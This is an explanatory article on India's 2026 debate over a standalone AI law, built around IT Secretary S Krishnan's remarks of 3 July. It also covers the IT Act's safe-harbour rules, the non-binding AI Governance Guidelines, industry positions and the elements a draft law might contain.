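# India's IT Secretary on the need for a dedicated AI law, July 2026

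## What Krishnan said, and the law he was talking about

India has no Act of Parliament devoted to artificial intelligence. The government handles AI through older statutes, chiefly the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on computers and online services, and through rules that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes under it. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide from the law firm CMS, dates the first binding duties specific to AI to 20 February 2026. These duties apply only to online platforms and concern deepfakes and other realistic AI-made media. In the summer of 2026, the two people at the top of the ministry began to say that India might need more than the existing statutes and rules.

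On 11 June, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that the country needed a new law for AI because the world had changed so much since 2000 (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). On Friday 3 July, S Krishnan, the ministry's secretary and most senior civil servant, said something similar in more guarded terms. As recently as December 2025, he had wanted no new AI law unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

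### The remarks of 3 July

Krishnan gave a speech on security at a cybersecurity summit in Delhi run by the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a business association. Prokerala's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026) reports that he asked the government to spend at least 15 per cent of its IT budget on cybersecurity. He made his comments on AI law while answering reporters on the sidelines, so they lack the precision of a prepared policy statement.

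The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes Krishnan most fully. He said existing provisions had so far been adequate for the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes and synthetic content, but an "additional regulation or law may be needed". MeitY had worked with the IT Rules and other parts of existing law, he said, and now "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said that he and Vaishnaw had both previously promised to consider regulation at the right moment, and that "the time is getting right, and we will start looking at it". When reporters asked about the timing of a law, he said officials could prepare a draft, but he would not comment on when it would finally emerge.

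Krishnan hedged almost every verb here. His phrase "regulation or law" also leaves two routes open, since an additional regulation could be another set of rules under the IT Act. His later phrase, "a separate legislation", suggests an Act of Parliament, and so does his refusal to give a date on the grounds that legislation was involved. In the quoted remarks, he named no harm that existing law had failed to address. He said that the old tools had worked so far but might not keep working, and anyone who wants a new statute still has to supply cases that support that forecast.

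Nadkarni thought that Vaishnaw's June interview seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. "Contradict" is a little strong for Krishnan, who had never ruled out a law. In November 2025, while arguing that innovation should come first, he added that the government "will not be found wanting" if a need for legislation arose, as Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required* reported. By July he had changed his mind about the timing, which was still a real shift for an official who had complained seven months earlier that India had many laws already.

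Krishnan also discussed three other matters that day: VPN providers that serve Indian users from abroad without registering, three Chinese apps that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove from their stores, and Meta's planned username feature for WhatsApp. Deshbandhu's *WhatsApp के यूजरनेम फीचर पर सरकार सख्त* (2026) reports that he called the feature a potentially serious cybersecurity issue.

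### Where the reports differ

DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing says Krishnan* matches The Pioneer's account almost word for word, and Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) carries the same main quotations. These three accounts probably rest on one reporter's notes, so their agreement adds little evidence of what Krishnan said. Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026), in The New Indian Express, is more independent. It has some different quotations, including "We may need to make a new law", with the same hedge as in the other accounts.

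Kumar's article also lists deepfakes and "labour-related issues" as the early concerns that existing law had managed to address, but none of the other accounts mentions labour. Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच* (2026), a report from the afternoon of 3 July, instead pairs deepfakes with "mislabelling", using the English word in Hindi script.

Mislabelling is the much more likely reading. Krishnan was explaining that the ministry had dealt with the first problems by making new rules under existing laws, and the rules it made in February require platforms to label AI-made media but don't mention employment. He also discussed deepfakes and labelling together in a February interview for The Federal's *Centre plans new law to counter AI deepfake menace, says MeitY Secretary*. A reporter in a crowd could easily hear "labelling" as "labour". Some doubt remains, because neither newspaper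 puts the disputed word in quotation marks, and the Hindi report mentions mislabelling in its own summary of the rules before reporting what the secretary said. But the labour version would mean that MeitY claimed to have dealt with AI's effects on work, and there is no other trace of such a claim.

Some of the coverage goes further than Krishnan did. DT Next's headline describes the "roll out" of a law as "in offing". Moneycontrol Hindi's headline says a new law will come soon, but the summary beneath it says only that work on one will start soon. Deccan Chronicle's opening sentence says new laws are likely "soon", and its next says the government plans to begin work. The article also quotes him as saying that "India's IT ministry" is exploring a dedicated framework. The head of that ministry is unlikely to refer to it that way, so the line may well be a journalist's summary mistakenly placed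 in quotation marks. The Free Press Journal stays closer to his remarks. It says Krishnan indicated that existing laws may no longer be sufficient, which is a fair inference, and it includes his view that they had worked for the early concerns. Several reports also include a promise to balance innovation and regulation, which Vaishnaw, not Krishnan, made in June.

The slow revamp of the IT Act is a reason to distinguish the secretary's words from the headlines. In 2023 Krishnan was already warning that technology had moved ahead of India's regulatory framework, and Outlook Business' *Current Mechanism For Internet Governance Appears Inadequate* reported that a Digital India Act, the planned successor to the IT Act, was expected within months. In July 2026 Nadkarni still described the revamp as in the works.

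### What a secretary can decide

The Department of Legal Affairs' *Power Duties*, an official description of government posts, describes a secretary to the Government of India as the administrative head of a ministry and the minister's principal adviser on policy. gfr.co.in's *Manual of Office Procedure* places the Council of Ministers, the prime minister and the President above the secretary. Krishnan can have a bill drafted, run consultations and advise Vaishnaw to take it forward, but he cannot commit the Cabinet or Parliament to it. His answer about timing at least described the limits of his job accurately.

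A draft must go through many stages to become law. The ministry may begin with a consultation paper, which sets out options and invites public comment before the government settles on a text. In October Vaishnaw promised one within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). By early December it was late. Officials then write a bill with the law ministry's drafting lawyers, and other ministries comment on it. Since 2014, government policy has been to publish draft bills for at least thirty days of public comment, though ministries have not always done so. The minister takes the bill to the Cabinet and, if the Cabinet approves, introduces it in either house of Parliament, which may send it to a committee for study. Both houses must pass the same text, and the President must assent.

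Even after assent, a law may not take effect immediately, because an Act can let the government set its starting date. UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations database of legislation, records that the IT Act was adopted on 9 June 2000 and entered into force on 17 October, about four months later. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and Nadkarni gives 13 May 2027 as the date it takes full effect, nearly four years later. If Parliament passed an AI Act in 2027 and it took as long, it would not be fully in operation until about 2031.

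### Advisory, rule and Act

Because a statute takes so long, a ministry that wants quick results uses other instruments. The weakest is an advisory, a letter or circular in which the ministry tells companies how it reads the law or what it would like them to do. An advisory creates no legal duty of its own, so a company that ignores one is in breach only if it also breaks a rule or an Act. Even so, most companies are reluctant to ignore the ministry that regulates them.

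A rule is legally binding. The government makes it under a power granted by an Act of Parliament, publishes it in the official gazette and lays it before Parliament, which can change or annul it but need not vote on it first. The IT Rules of 2021, which set out the duties of online platforms, were made this way under the IT Act. The main advantage of rules is speed. MeitY notified the deepfake amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

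A rule cannot go further than its parent Act allows, and a court can strike it down if it does. CMS describes the February amendments as subordinate legislation that applies only to intermediaries and is not a general AI statute. The government would need to rely on another law to place duties on a company that trains an AI model but doesn't host other people's posts, or on a bank that uses AI to refuse loans.

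Unlike rules made under an existing Act, a new Act of Parliament can create new duties for anyone, along with new offences, penalties and regulators, within the limits of the Constitution. Krishnan's "additional regulation or law" therefore covers two very different options. MeitY could finish new rules under the IT Act in weeks, but they would apply only to companies that the Act already covers. A new Act could cover the whole field but would take years.

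### The IT Act and its intermediaries

Parliament passed the IT Act mainly to give electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. As later amended, the Act also punishes identity theft (section 66C) and cheating by impersonating someone online (section 66D). Section 70 covers computer systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy, public health or public order. The central government can designate these systems as critical information infrastructure and give them protected status, as Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, also draws its powers from the Act.

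None of these provisions mentions AI, but the government does not see that as an obstacle. Nadkarni's next *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for IT, told Parliament in July 2026 that the Act is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to computers and online services whatever technology they use. *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, lists the IT Act first among the laws the government applies to AI and also includes the criminal code.

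The Act's treatment of intermediaries matters most for AI-made content. An intermediary is a service that receives, stores or carries other people's content, such as an internet provider, a messaging app or a video site. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) points out that the Act of 2000 made no reference to social media, which could hardly have been foreseen at the time. Social networks came under the Act anyway because they fit the definition, and the government has regulated them as intermediaries ever since. It is harder to say whether a chatbot fits. Prasada said it depends on the nature and functions of the service.

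Under section 79 of the Act, an intermediary is not liable for content that its users post or send. This protection is known as safe harbour. A video site with millions of uploads a day could not operate if it were as liable for each one as its author.

Lawgist's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* reproduces the conditions for this protection. The service must either provide only access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing its recipients, and selecting or altering its contents. In both cases it must also exercise "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes. This last condition gives the IT Rules their force. MeitY can add a condition to the exemption by adding a duty to the Rules, without going back to Parliament.

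Indian Kanoon's *Section 79(3) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* sets out other ways a service can lose safe harbour. It can take part in the unlawful act, for example by aiding or inducing it, or it can leave material up after learning that someone is using it to break the law. The Supreme Court narrowed the second ground in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The knowledge must come from a court order or a government notification, so a complaint from an ordinary user is not enough.

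Suppose a swindler uploads a deepfake of a well-known banker recommending a fraudulent investment. The video site did not make the clip, so at first it is not liable for it. At ten in the morning, an authorised official orders the site to take the clip down. The agency report *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) notes that sites have had three hours to comply since February, down from 36. If the site removes the clip by one o'clock, it keeps its exemption from liability under section 79, but it loses the exemption if the clip is still up that evening. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the government told Parliament in July that sites lose this protection when they fail to comply.

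A platform that loses the exemption is liable only if a victim or prosecutor shows that it broke some other law, such as the provision on cheating by impersonation. The Federal describes platforms as facing prosecution "under Section 79", but that section creates no offence and only provides the exemption. Without the exemption, a platform must defend itself on the facts, and the prospect of doing so repeatedly is usually enough of a threat to a large platform with many users.

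MeitY was using that threat the week Krishnan spoke. On 1 July it sent Meta a notice about WhatsApp usernames, which would let people chat without revealing their phone numbers. According to The Pioneer's *Govt seeks pause on WhatsApp usernames* (2026), the ministry feared more fraud and impersonation, reminded Meta that its exemption under section 79 depends on due diligence, demanded an explanation within three days and told it to hold back the feature until the government was satisfied. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Team Meets Govt Officials on User Name Issue* (2026) reported that a team from Meta met ministry officials on 3 July, the day of the summit. No court had found the feature unlawful, and section 79 contains no procedure for approving products. Nadkarni records that the episode led people to ask whether the government had begun to treat safe harbour as a licence that companies must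 obtain before launch.

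## The case for relying on existing law

In December 2025, Krishnan argued at three events in under two weeks that India could manage without a new AI law. He was most blunt on 16 December, at a meeting of the business association Assocham. "As it is, we are a country with many laws," he said, according to the news agency report in Rediff's *AI Regulation*. He was "always" inclined to avoid another one "unless you absolutely have to", and to see first what officials could do with existing laws. He did not want to get in the way of innovation under any circumstances, but he warned that the government would act if AI caused harm.

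According to the same report, he said that the "Intellectual Property (IP) Act" and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act already covered a fair number of AI issues. India has no Intellectual Property Act, since copyright, patents and trade marks each have their own statute. He very probably said "IT Act", which he had mentioned alongside the data protection law eight days earlier.

Krishnan's fullest argument for relying on existing law is in *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said the IT Act and its rules could deal "fairly effectively" with deepfakes and misrepresentation, and the data protection Act would govern how companies used personal data. In some other areas, he said, it was "a little premature to legislate". India would watch how AI laws worked in other countries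 and regulate later if it had to. In the meantime, he expected companies to follow standards voluntarily, as he said social media firms often had.

This argument depends on waiting being safer than legislating early. India can still pass a law later and copy what has worked abroad, while companies must live with a bad early law until Parliament corrects it. But waiting is safer only if existing law deals with the serious harms in the meantime and officials notice early enough when it stops doing so. Since a new Act can take years, a ministry that waits for clear proof of failure could get its remedy very late.

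Krishnan also had an economic reason. He told CSIS that MeitY saw itself "primarily as a promoter" of AI. The ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion that subsidises computing power for startups and researchers. According to KNN India's *Existing Laws Adequate For AI Risks, Excessive Regulation May Hurt Innovation* (2025), he told another business audience that month that "innovation is the primary objective." A ministry charged with growing an industry has an incentive to regulate it lightly, so its assurance that existing law is sufficient needs checking against the statutes.

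### What the Governance Guidelines recommend

The policy behind these remarks is in MeitY's non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the guidelines after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. At the launch, Krishnan said the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

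The committee wanted India's existing sector regulators to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. It judged that existing laws could address many of the risks, so India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It also called for an urgent review of those laws to find gaps, which the government should fill with targeted amendments. Its action plan includes new laws only in the long term, in response to "emerging risks and capabilities".

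One of the committee's examples shows the appeal of relying on existing law. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families use them to abort girls. An AI model that reads radiology images could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the Act that contains the ban. The officials who enforce the ban are likely to notice this problem, which the drafters of a general AI statute could easily overlook. An amendment to the Act would also apply to the clinics and doctors it already regulates.

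The committee adapted seven principles from a report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank: trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit almost any AI policy. "Innovation over restraint" is a more useful guide for officials because it means favouring innovation when other considerations are equal.

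The committee recommended an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators to run the system, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, where companies could report failures confidentially and without fear of penalties. The database would provide the evidence that a policy of waiting depends on.

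The India AI Governance Guidelines give no one new legal powers. On 19 December 2025 Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament that they created no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The Press Information Bureau published his answer under the title *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), which is misleading because a non-binding document cannot forbid anything. If a company releases a dangerous system, only an existing statute or a sector's regulator can stop it. The Bureau's later summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks cannot be legally enforced and that it is not clear enough how developers, deployers and users should share liability.

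The committee also wrote that the IT Act needed an update, because its definition of an intermediary includes cyber cafes but does not clearly cover systems that generate their own content. Copyright law allows some copying for private research, but the committee thought this exception might not cover many kinds of AI training. Parliament would have to vote to change either Act. The policy of relying on existing law therefore always included passing some amendments, and the dispute is over whether India also needs a separate Act.

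### Which law is meant to catch which harm

An annexe to the Guidelines matches particular harms to the statutes that might apply. *India's AI Governance Regime* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), an article from the law firm AK & Partners, gives many of the sections and penalties. The table combines both sources.

| Harm | Main laws | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Using a deepfake to impersonate someone and cheat others | IT Act, section 66D; criminal code, section 319 | Under the IT Act, up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees |
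| Making sexual images of children with AI | IT Act, section 67B; criminal code; child protection law | Under the IT Act, up to five years in prison for a first conviction and seven for a second |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Companies need consent or another ground that the Act recognises |
| Advertising an AI service with false claims | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | A central authority can stop the advertisement and impose penalties |
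| Reproducing protected work in AI output without permission | Copyright Act, 1957 | The owner can sue for infringement |
| Distorting the securities market with trading algorithms | Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) Act, 1992 | SEBI, the markets regulator, can act against manipulation |
| Discriminating against job applicants with AI tools | Four Acts, on disability, transgender people, wages, and caste and tribal atrocities | Each protects particular groups or covers particular conduct |

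The criminal provisions have an advantage over a law written around AI because a prosecutor does not have to prove that the software meets a legal definition of AI. Cheating by impersonation is the same offence whether the swindler uses a forged letter or a cloned voice. But these provisions punish the swindler only after the crime, if the police can find him, and they do not require the company that built the voice-cloning tool to test it before release.

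The hiring row is the weakest. If a recruitment tool marks down applicants because of their religion or home district, none of the four Acts gives them an obvious remedy against a private employer. The training data row is also weaker than it looks, because the committee listed the scope of the exemption for publicly available personal data as an unsettled question.

Finance is the best example of this approach. Banks need the RBI's permission to operate, and it can impose conditions on them without a new AI law from Parliament. MeitY's Guidelines cite the RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework and its 2022 digital lending guidelines, which require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. In August 2025 an RBI committee proposed that banks' boards approve AI policies and that banks report AI failures, including bias. SEBI consulted on guidelines for AI in the securities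 market in June 2025, and the insurance regulator has cybersecurity guidelines that affect the use of AI in underwriting and claims. But many businesses that use AI, such as recruitment agencies, have no comparable regulator.

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan through a bank's app, an AI model reads her bank statements and tax records, and the bank turns her down. Under the data protection Act, the bank needs her consent or another lawful ground to use the records, and it must take care that the data it uses to make a decision about her is accurate. She can ask it to correct mistakes and can complain to the Data Protection Board. If the bank advertised the model as more reliable than it is, consumer law applies. If hackers steal her records because the bank was careless, she can seek compensation under section 43A of the IT Act, and anyone who uses them to borrow in her name commits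 identity theft under section 66C. The RBI can also examine how the bank lends.

India already has a good deal of law that applies here, even without an AI Act, but it would help her less if the data were accurate and the model marked her down for living in a district where most people share her caste. The model would then be using the district, a seemingly neutral fact, as a proxy for caste, a protected characteristic. Krishnamurthy notes that the law on such proxies is uncertain and that the data protection Act has no separate rules for automated decisions. The RBI could still order banks to test their models for this kind of bias, which is how the committee would want the government to close the gap. Much of her protection also depends on the data protection Act, which does not take full effect until May 2027.

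### Why the ministry was wary of regulating

The government's reluctance goes back at least to 5 April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that day that the government was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth, according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, but pointed to official papers on responsible AI and work on standards. But Sridhar Vembu, head of the software company Zoho, had written to the government a few days earlier to ask for immediate regulation, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

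The ministry departed from that statement two months later, when it indicated that it would regulate AI through the planned Digital India Act, as Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) recounts. The commentary argued that India should not rush into a comprehensive law that might soon be out of date. India has not rushed, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the Act as a draft. By contrast, the ministry took its deepfake rules from published draft to binding law in only four months, and it would still be without them if it had waited for the Act to deal with deepfakes.

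On 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". According to IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, MeitY also told platforms to label output that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, prevent bias and threats to elections, and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done. The advisory was not binding, but it warned of penalties under the IT Act.

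The ministry had not defined "untested" or "Indian Internet". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, tried to calm startups by posting on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms, but the official text contained no such limit. Experts warned that requiring permission would stifle smaller companies. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission and reporting requirements. It still asked companies to label unreliable models as fallible, and it widened the warning about prosecution to include users.

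Mohanty and Sahu (2024) wrote in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, that the first advisory "jolted the industry". One official suggested to them that it reflected another agency's influence rather than MeitY's own idea, while a second official, who was involved in AI policy, complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The ministry's caution was evidently never the view of the whole government.

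Opponents of a new law can fairly cite the advisory as a warning about haste, but it is weaker evidence against a statute. Officials produced it under the existing system, without public consultation or a vote, and left companies unsure whether they had to obey. A bill would at least have had to define its terms, and Parliament could have questioned them. By December 2024, Vaishnaw's position was easier to defend. When a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether the government planned an AI law, he gave no direct yes or no in his written answer, MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024). He pointed to the IT Rules, the threat of losing safe harbour, the data protection Act and an advisory group working on a framework for AI.

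### What industry wanted

Industry favoured existing law. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and none of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone AI law. One said it was more important for India to get regulation right than to act swiftly. Most of the activists, academics and lawyers also opposed a comprehensive law for the time being, but for different reasons. One scholar thought a single statute might lack the nuance that AI requires. But the academics thought existing laws were poorly equipped for some new risks, and one scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies.

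Not every company opposed all new legislation. The same study records that Microsoft had advocated new laws for highly capable foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products are built on. A company can accept rules for a few powerful models and still object to an Act that covers every business using AI.

Nasscom, the main trade body for India's technology companies, was delighted with the Governance Guidelines. It said they followed its own recommendation to rely on existing statutes, find real gaps and make targeted amendments before considering any "new horizontal law", meaning one that applies across all sectors. Nasscom described the statement that India did not need a separate law as a "near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. It also argued that governments should learn from actual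 incidents and avoid regulating hypothetical harms. That works for frequent, modest harms such as misleading advertisements, because regulators can learn from each case, but it works much less well for a rare disaster such as a major attack on a power grid, where the first incident may be the one that the law should have prevented.

The American Chamber of Commerce in India took a similar view in December. Its director, Pranav Mishra, praised India for keeping the field "quite open" while other governments narrowed it (Lokmat Times, *India's regulatory stance on AI sets it apart globally*, 2025). Patel's *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* (2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex, was less enthusiastic and described India as "gambling on existing laws". The two business groups were welcoming a policy that suited their members, so their approval is good evidence of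 what companies wanted but little evidence of whether the public has enough protection.

### How firm was the policy?

Two days before the ministry released the Guidelines, the Financial Express reported the opposite policy. In *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act*, Raj (2025) cited unnamed official sources who said a "full-fledged AI law" would follow the deepfake rules. They wanted the law in order to avoid legal challenges. Legal experts told the newspaper that someone could contest the rules in court because the IT Act does not deal specifically with AI.

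These officials worried that the rules might not survive, which weakens the argument that the existing system is sufficient. They did not claim that AI had produced a harm the rules could not reach. If the IT Act cannot support duties on AI-made media, the ministry loses its fastest tool, but an amendment to the Act could fix that without a separate statute. The scope of the planned law is also unclear from the report, which refers to "comprehensive legislation" on AI but describes a bill that would address deepfakes and other synthetic content. No such bill had become public by early December 2026.

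Krishnan's February 2026 interview with The Federal is weaker evidence of a plan to legislate. The headline announces a new law against deepfakes, but the article says only that the government was willing to introduce one and was keeping its options open, and it does not quote Krishnan promising legislation. He had just secured new labelling rules, and it would have been odd for him to call them inadequate before they took effect.

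The Financial Express report suggests that some officials were already preparing a statute while the ministry publicly denied the need for one. Even the public position was conditional. The committee had ruled out a separate law only "at this stage", and Krishnan told CSIS that the government would be ready to step in if the need arose. Pressure to do so was growing by March 2026, when a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). The ministry could therefore change its position that summer without abandoning its reasoning. But that reasoning requires reviewing existing laws and trying to amend them before passing a separate Act, so the ministry still has to identify the gaps that amendments cannot fill.

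## The case for a separate statute, and how far it has got

The government's clearest statement against a new law came on 19 December 2025, in Prasada's answer to the Rajya Sabha about the Governance Guidelines. According to the Press Information Bureau's version of the answer, the Guidelines held that "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", which matched the government's overall approach. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) refers to the same answer, noting that the government had said a cross-sector law was "not needed at that stage". Prasada rejected only a single law for all sectors, and only for the time being, so a bill confined to deepfakes would have been consistent with his answer.

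Four months later, officials were discussing the kind of cross-sector law that he had rejected. In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The committee behind the Guidelines had proposed it as the AI Governance Group. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, cited unnamed senior officials who expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering any company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. The group itself had not announced such a plan.

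Much of the group's reported agenda had little to do with regulation. Officials expected the group to direct most of its funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months. It also planned to identify which jobs AI threatened and to retrain workers.

### From an interview to a promise to draft

Vaishnaw announced the change of policy in his interview of 11 June. Nadkarni reports him saying that "the world of AI is very different" from the world in which Parliament passed the IT Act. According to The Pioneer, he was already talking to industry. Nadkarni thought the government might put the new provisions into its revamp of the IT Act. That would not have been a new idea, since a Carnegie India study found that the ministry's 2023 blueprint for the Digital India Act referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems".

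On 9 July, Krishnan announced that the government would open discussions with different groups of stakeholders and begin drafting a law, according to Nadkarni's August column. Six days earlier, Krishnan had told reporters that the time for separate legislation had probably come. Nadkarni considered the announcement more than a routine consultation, but noted that the law's form, scope and relationship with existing statutes were still undecided.

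Krishnan was more cautious about timing in an interview with the business channel NDTV Profit. He said designing the framework would "take some time", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), published on 19 July. On 4 August he spoke at the launch of a platform for evaluating AI models, mainly about how India could avoid depending on any one country for its AI technology. Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists among its key points that the government was "actively considering" an AI law. That phrase is the website's, so although it sounds weaker than a promise to begin drafting, it is poor evidence that Krishnan had retreated.

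The government introduced no AI bill during the parliamentary session from 20 July to 13 August. Individual members proposed three bills on children's online safety, but Nadkarni expected none of them to be taken up.

### The government's reasons

In June, Vaishnaw gave the IT Act's age as the reason for a new law. Age alone is a poor reason to replace a statute, and India still uses a Contract Act from 1872. Prasada told Parliament in July, while his minister and the secretary were calling for a new law, that the IT Act already applies to AI because it is technology-neutral. Both positions can be right, because an Act can apply to AI companies without requiring them to do anything in particular before they release a model. One of the officials who spoke to Aryan in April put the case better than Vaishnaw did, saying that India has rules for governing internet companies, but AI presents "a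 different set of challenges".

The second reason is that the risks have changed. On 23 October Vaishnaw said they now warranted a law and additional regulation, but EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change. He had been more specific on 8 October, saying that deepfakes were improving so quickly that people found them harder and harder to recognise. But in July Krishnan had used deepfakes as his example of a problem that existing law had handled adequately. The problem may have become much worse by October, or the minister may have had a lower opinion of the existing rules than his secretary did, but until one of them explains the difference, deepfakes are an awkward example for a government that wants a new statute.

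AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal with little human supervision, are a better candidate because existing law has had less time to deal with them. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (23 September 2026) reported that recent incidents had renewed debate over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing of the most advanced systems.

Krishnan himself argued in July that other governments were moving towards regulating AI. "Globally, there's a belief that AI needs to be regulated," he told NDTV Profit. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of regulation, yet was now restricting access to certain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. India had exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose members discuss AI infrastructure and access to computing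 power.

This is a lower standard than the one he set in December 2025, when he wanted to see how foreign AI laws worked before India wrote its own. In July he pointed out that other countries were regulating, but gave no evidence that their laws were working. Foreign legislation would make an Indian law cheaper for international companies, which could reuse tests and paperwork they already produce for Europe. That benefit depends on India having similar requirements, but IANS reports that the government does not intend to copy either the EU's comprehensive AI Act or the lighter approach the United States first took.

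Nadkarni suggests a reason that the officials did not give, which is that a central law could bring some order to a growing collection of principles, new institutions, sector rules and court decisions. On 2 July, for example, the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because they rested on fake AI-generated precedents. It also told the Bar Council of India to form a committee on discipline for advocates who file such citations. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found, at this preliminary stage, that copyright law's fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training its models.

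The ANI case concerns one of the gaps the Guidelines committee identified, so courts can fill some gaps without a new Act. But they do so one dispute at a time, and a preliminary finding gives other AI companies little certainty. Regulators can also make new rules under their existing powers. On 24 June the RBI published draft guidance on the risks of models that banks and other lenders use, including AI systems bought from outside suppliers, as Nadkarni records. The need for a statute is therefore weaker in banking than in sectors without a strong regulator.

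The most concrete reason for an Act may still be the fear, reported by Raj in November 2025, that the ministry's AI rules could be challenged in court. Neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan made this argument in the remarks newspapers reported in 2026, perhaps because they were reluctant to cast doubt on rules the ministry was enforcing.

Both men also promised restraint. Krishnan wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules", with guardrails that AI platforms must follow but that do not stifle innovation. That description is too general to settle much. He also said that "the law has to keep pace with technology" and admitted that designing such a framework was a challenge.

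That difficulty should affect how officials write the Act. If it covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers then found ways to build equally dangerous models with less, Parliament would have to amend it to cover them. A statute that set broad duties and let the ministry fill in the details through rules would last longer, but it would also give the ministry much of the power to decide what the law requires. The IT Act already works this way, which is how MeitY could act so quickly on deepfakes and WhatsApp usernames.

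### What the law might contain

On 22 July The Indian Express reported that the ministry was examining a standalone AI law, separate from the IT Act. Three websites that prepare candidates for the civil service examinations summarised the article: Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026) and Ease My Prep's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* (2026). According to these summaries, the ministry was considering four main elements:

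- **Consent for synthetic media.** The law would deal with AI-made media that uses a person's image or voice without permission.
- **Limits on AI agents.** The government would consider how independently an agent may act, and whether it may keep and reuse data after it finishes a task. Officials were studying Singapore's framework for agents as a possible model.
- **Liability.** The law would settle who is responsible for what AI models produce. The ministry had asked two legal experts from the private sector to draft separate frameworks.
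- **Regulatory sandboxes.** The ministry would consult the RBI and the markets regulator, SEBI, about supervised trials of AI in areas such as finance and public services.

The three summaries draw on the same newspaper article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ on how far the work had gone. Ease My Prep says in one place that the ministry was "exploring" a law and in another that it was drafting one. Anantam IAS is more careful, saying that no draft bill accompanied the report and that these were proposals under examination. That account fits better with the ministry having just asked two experts for competing drafts on liability, which suggests that officials had not settled the question.

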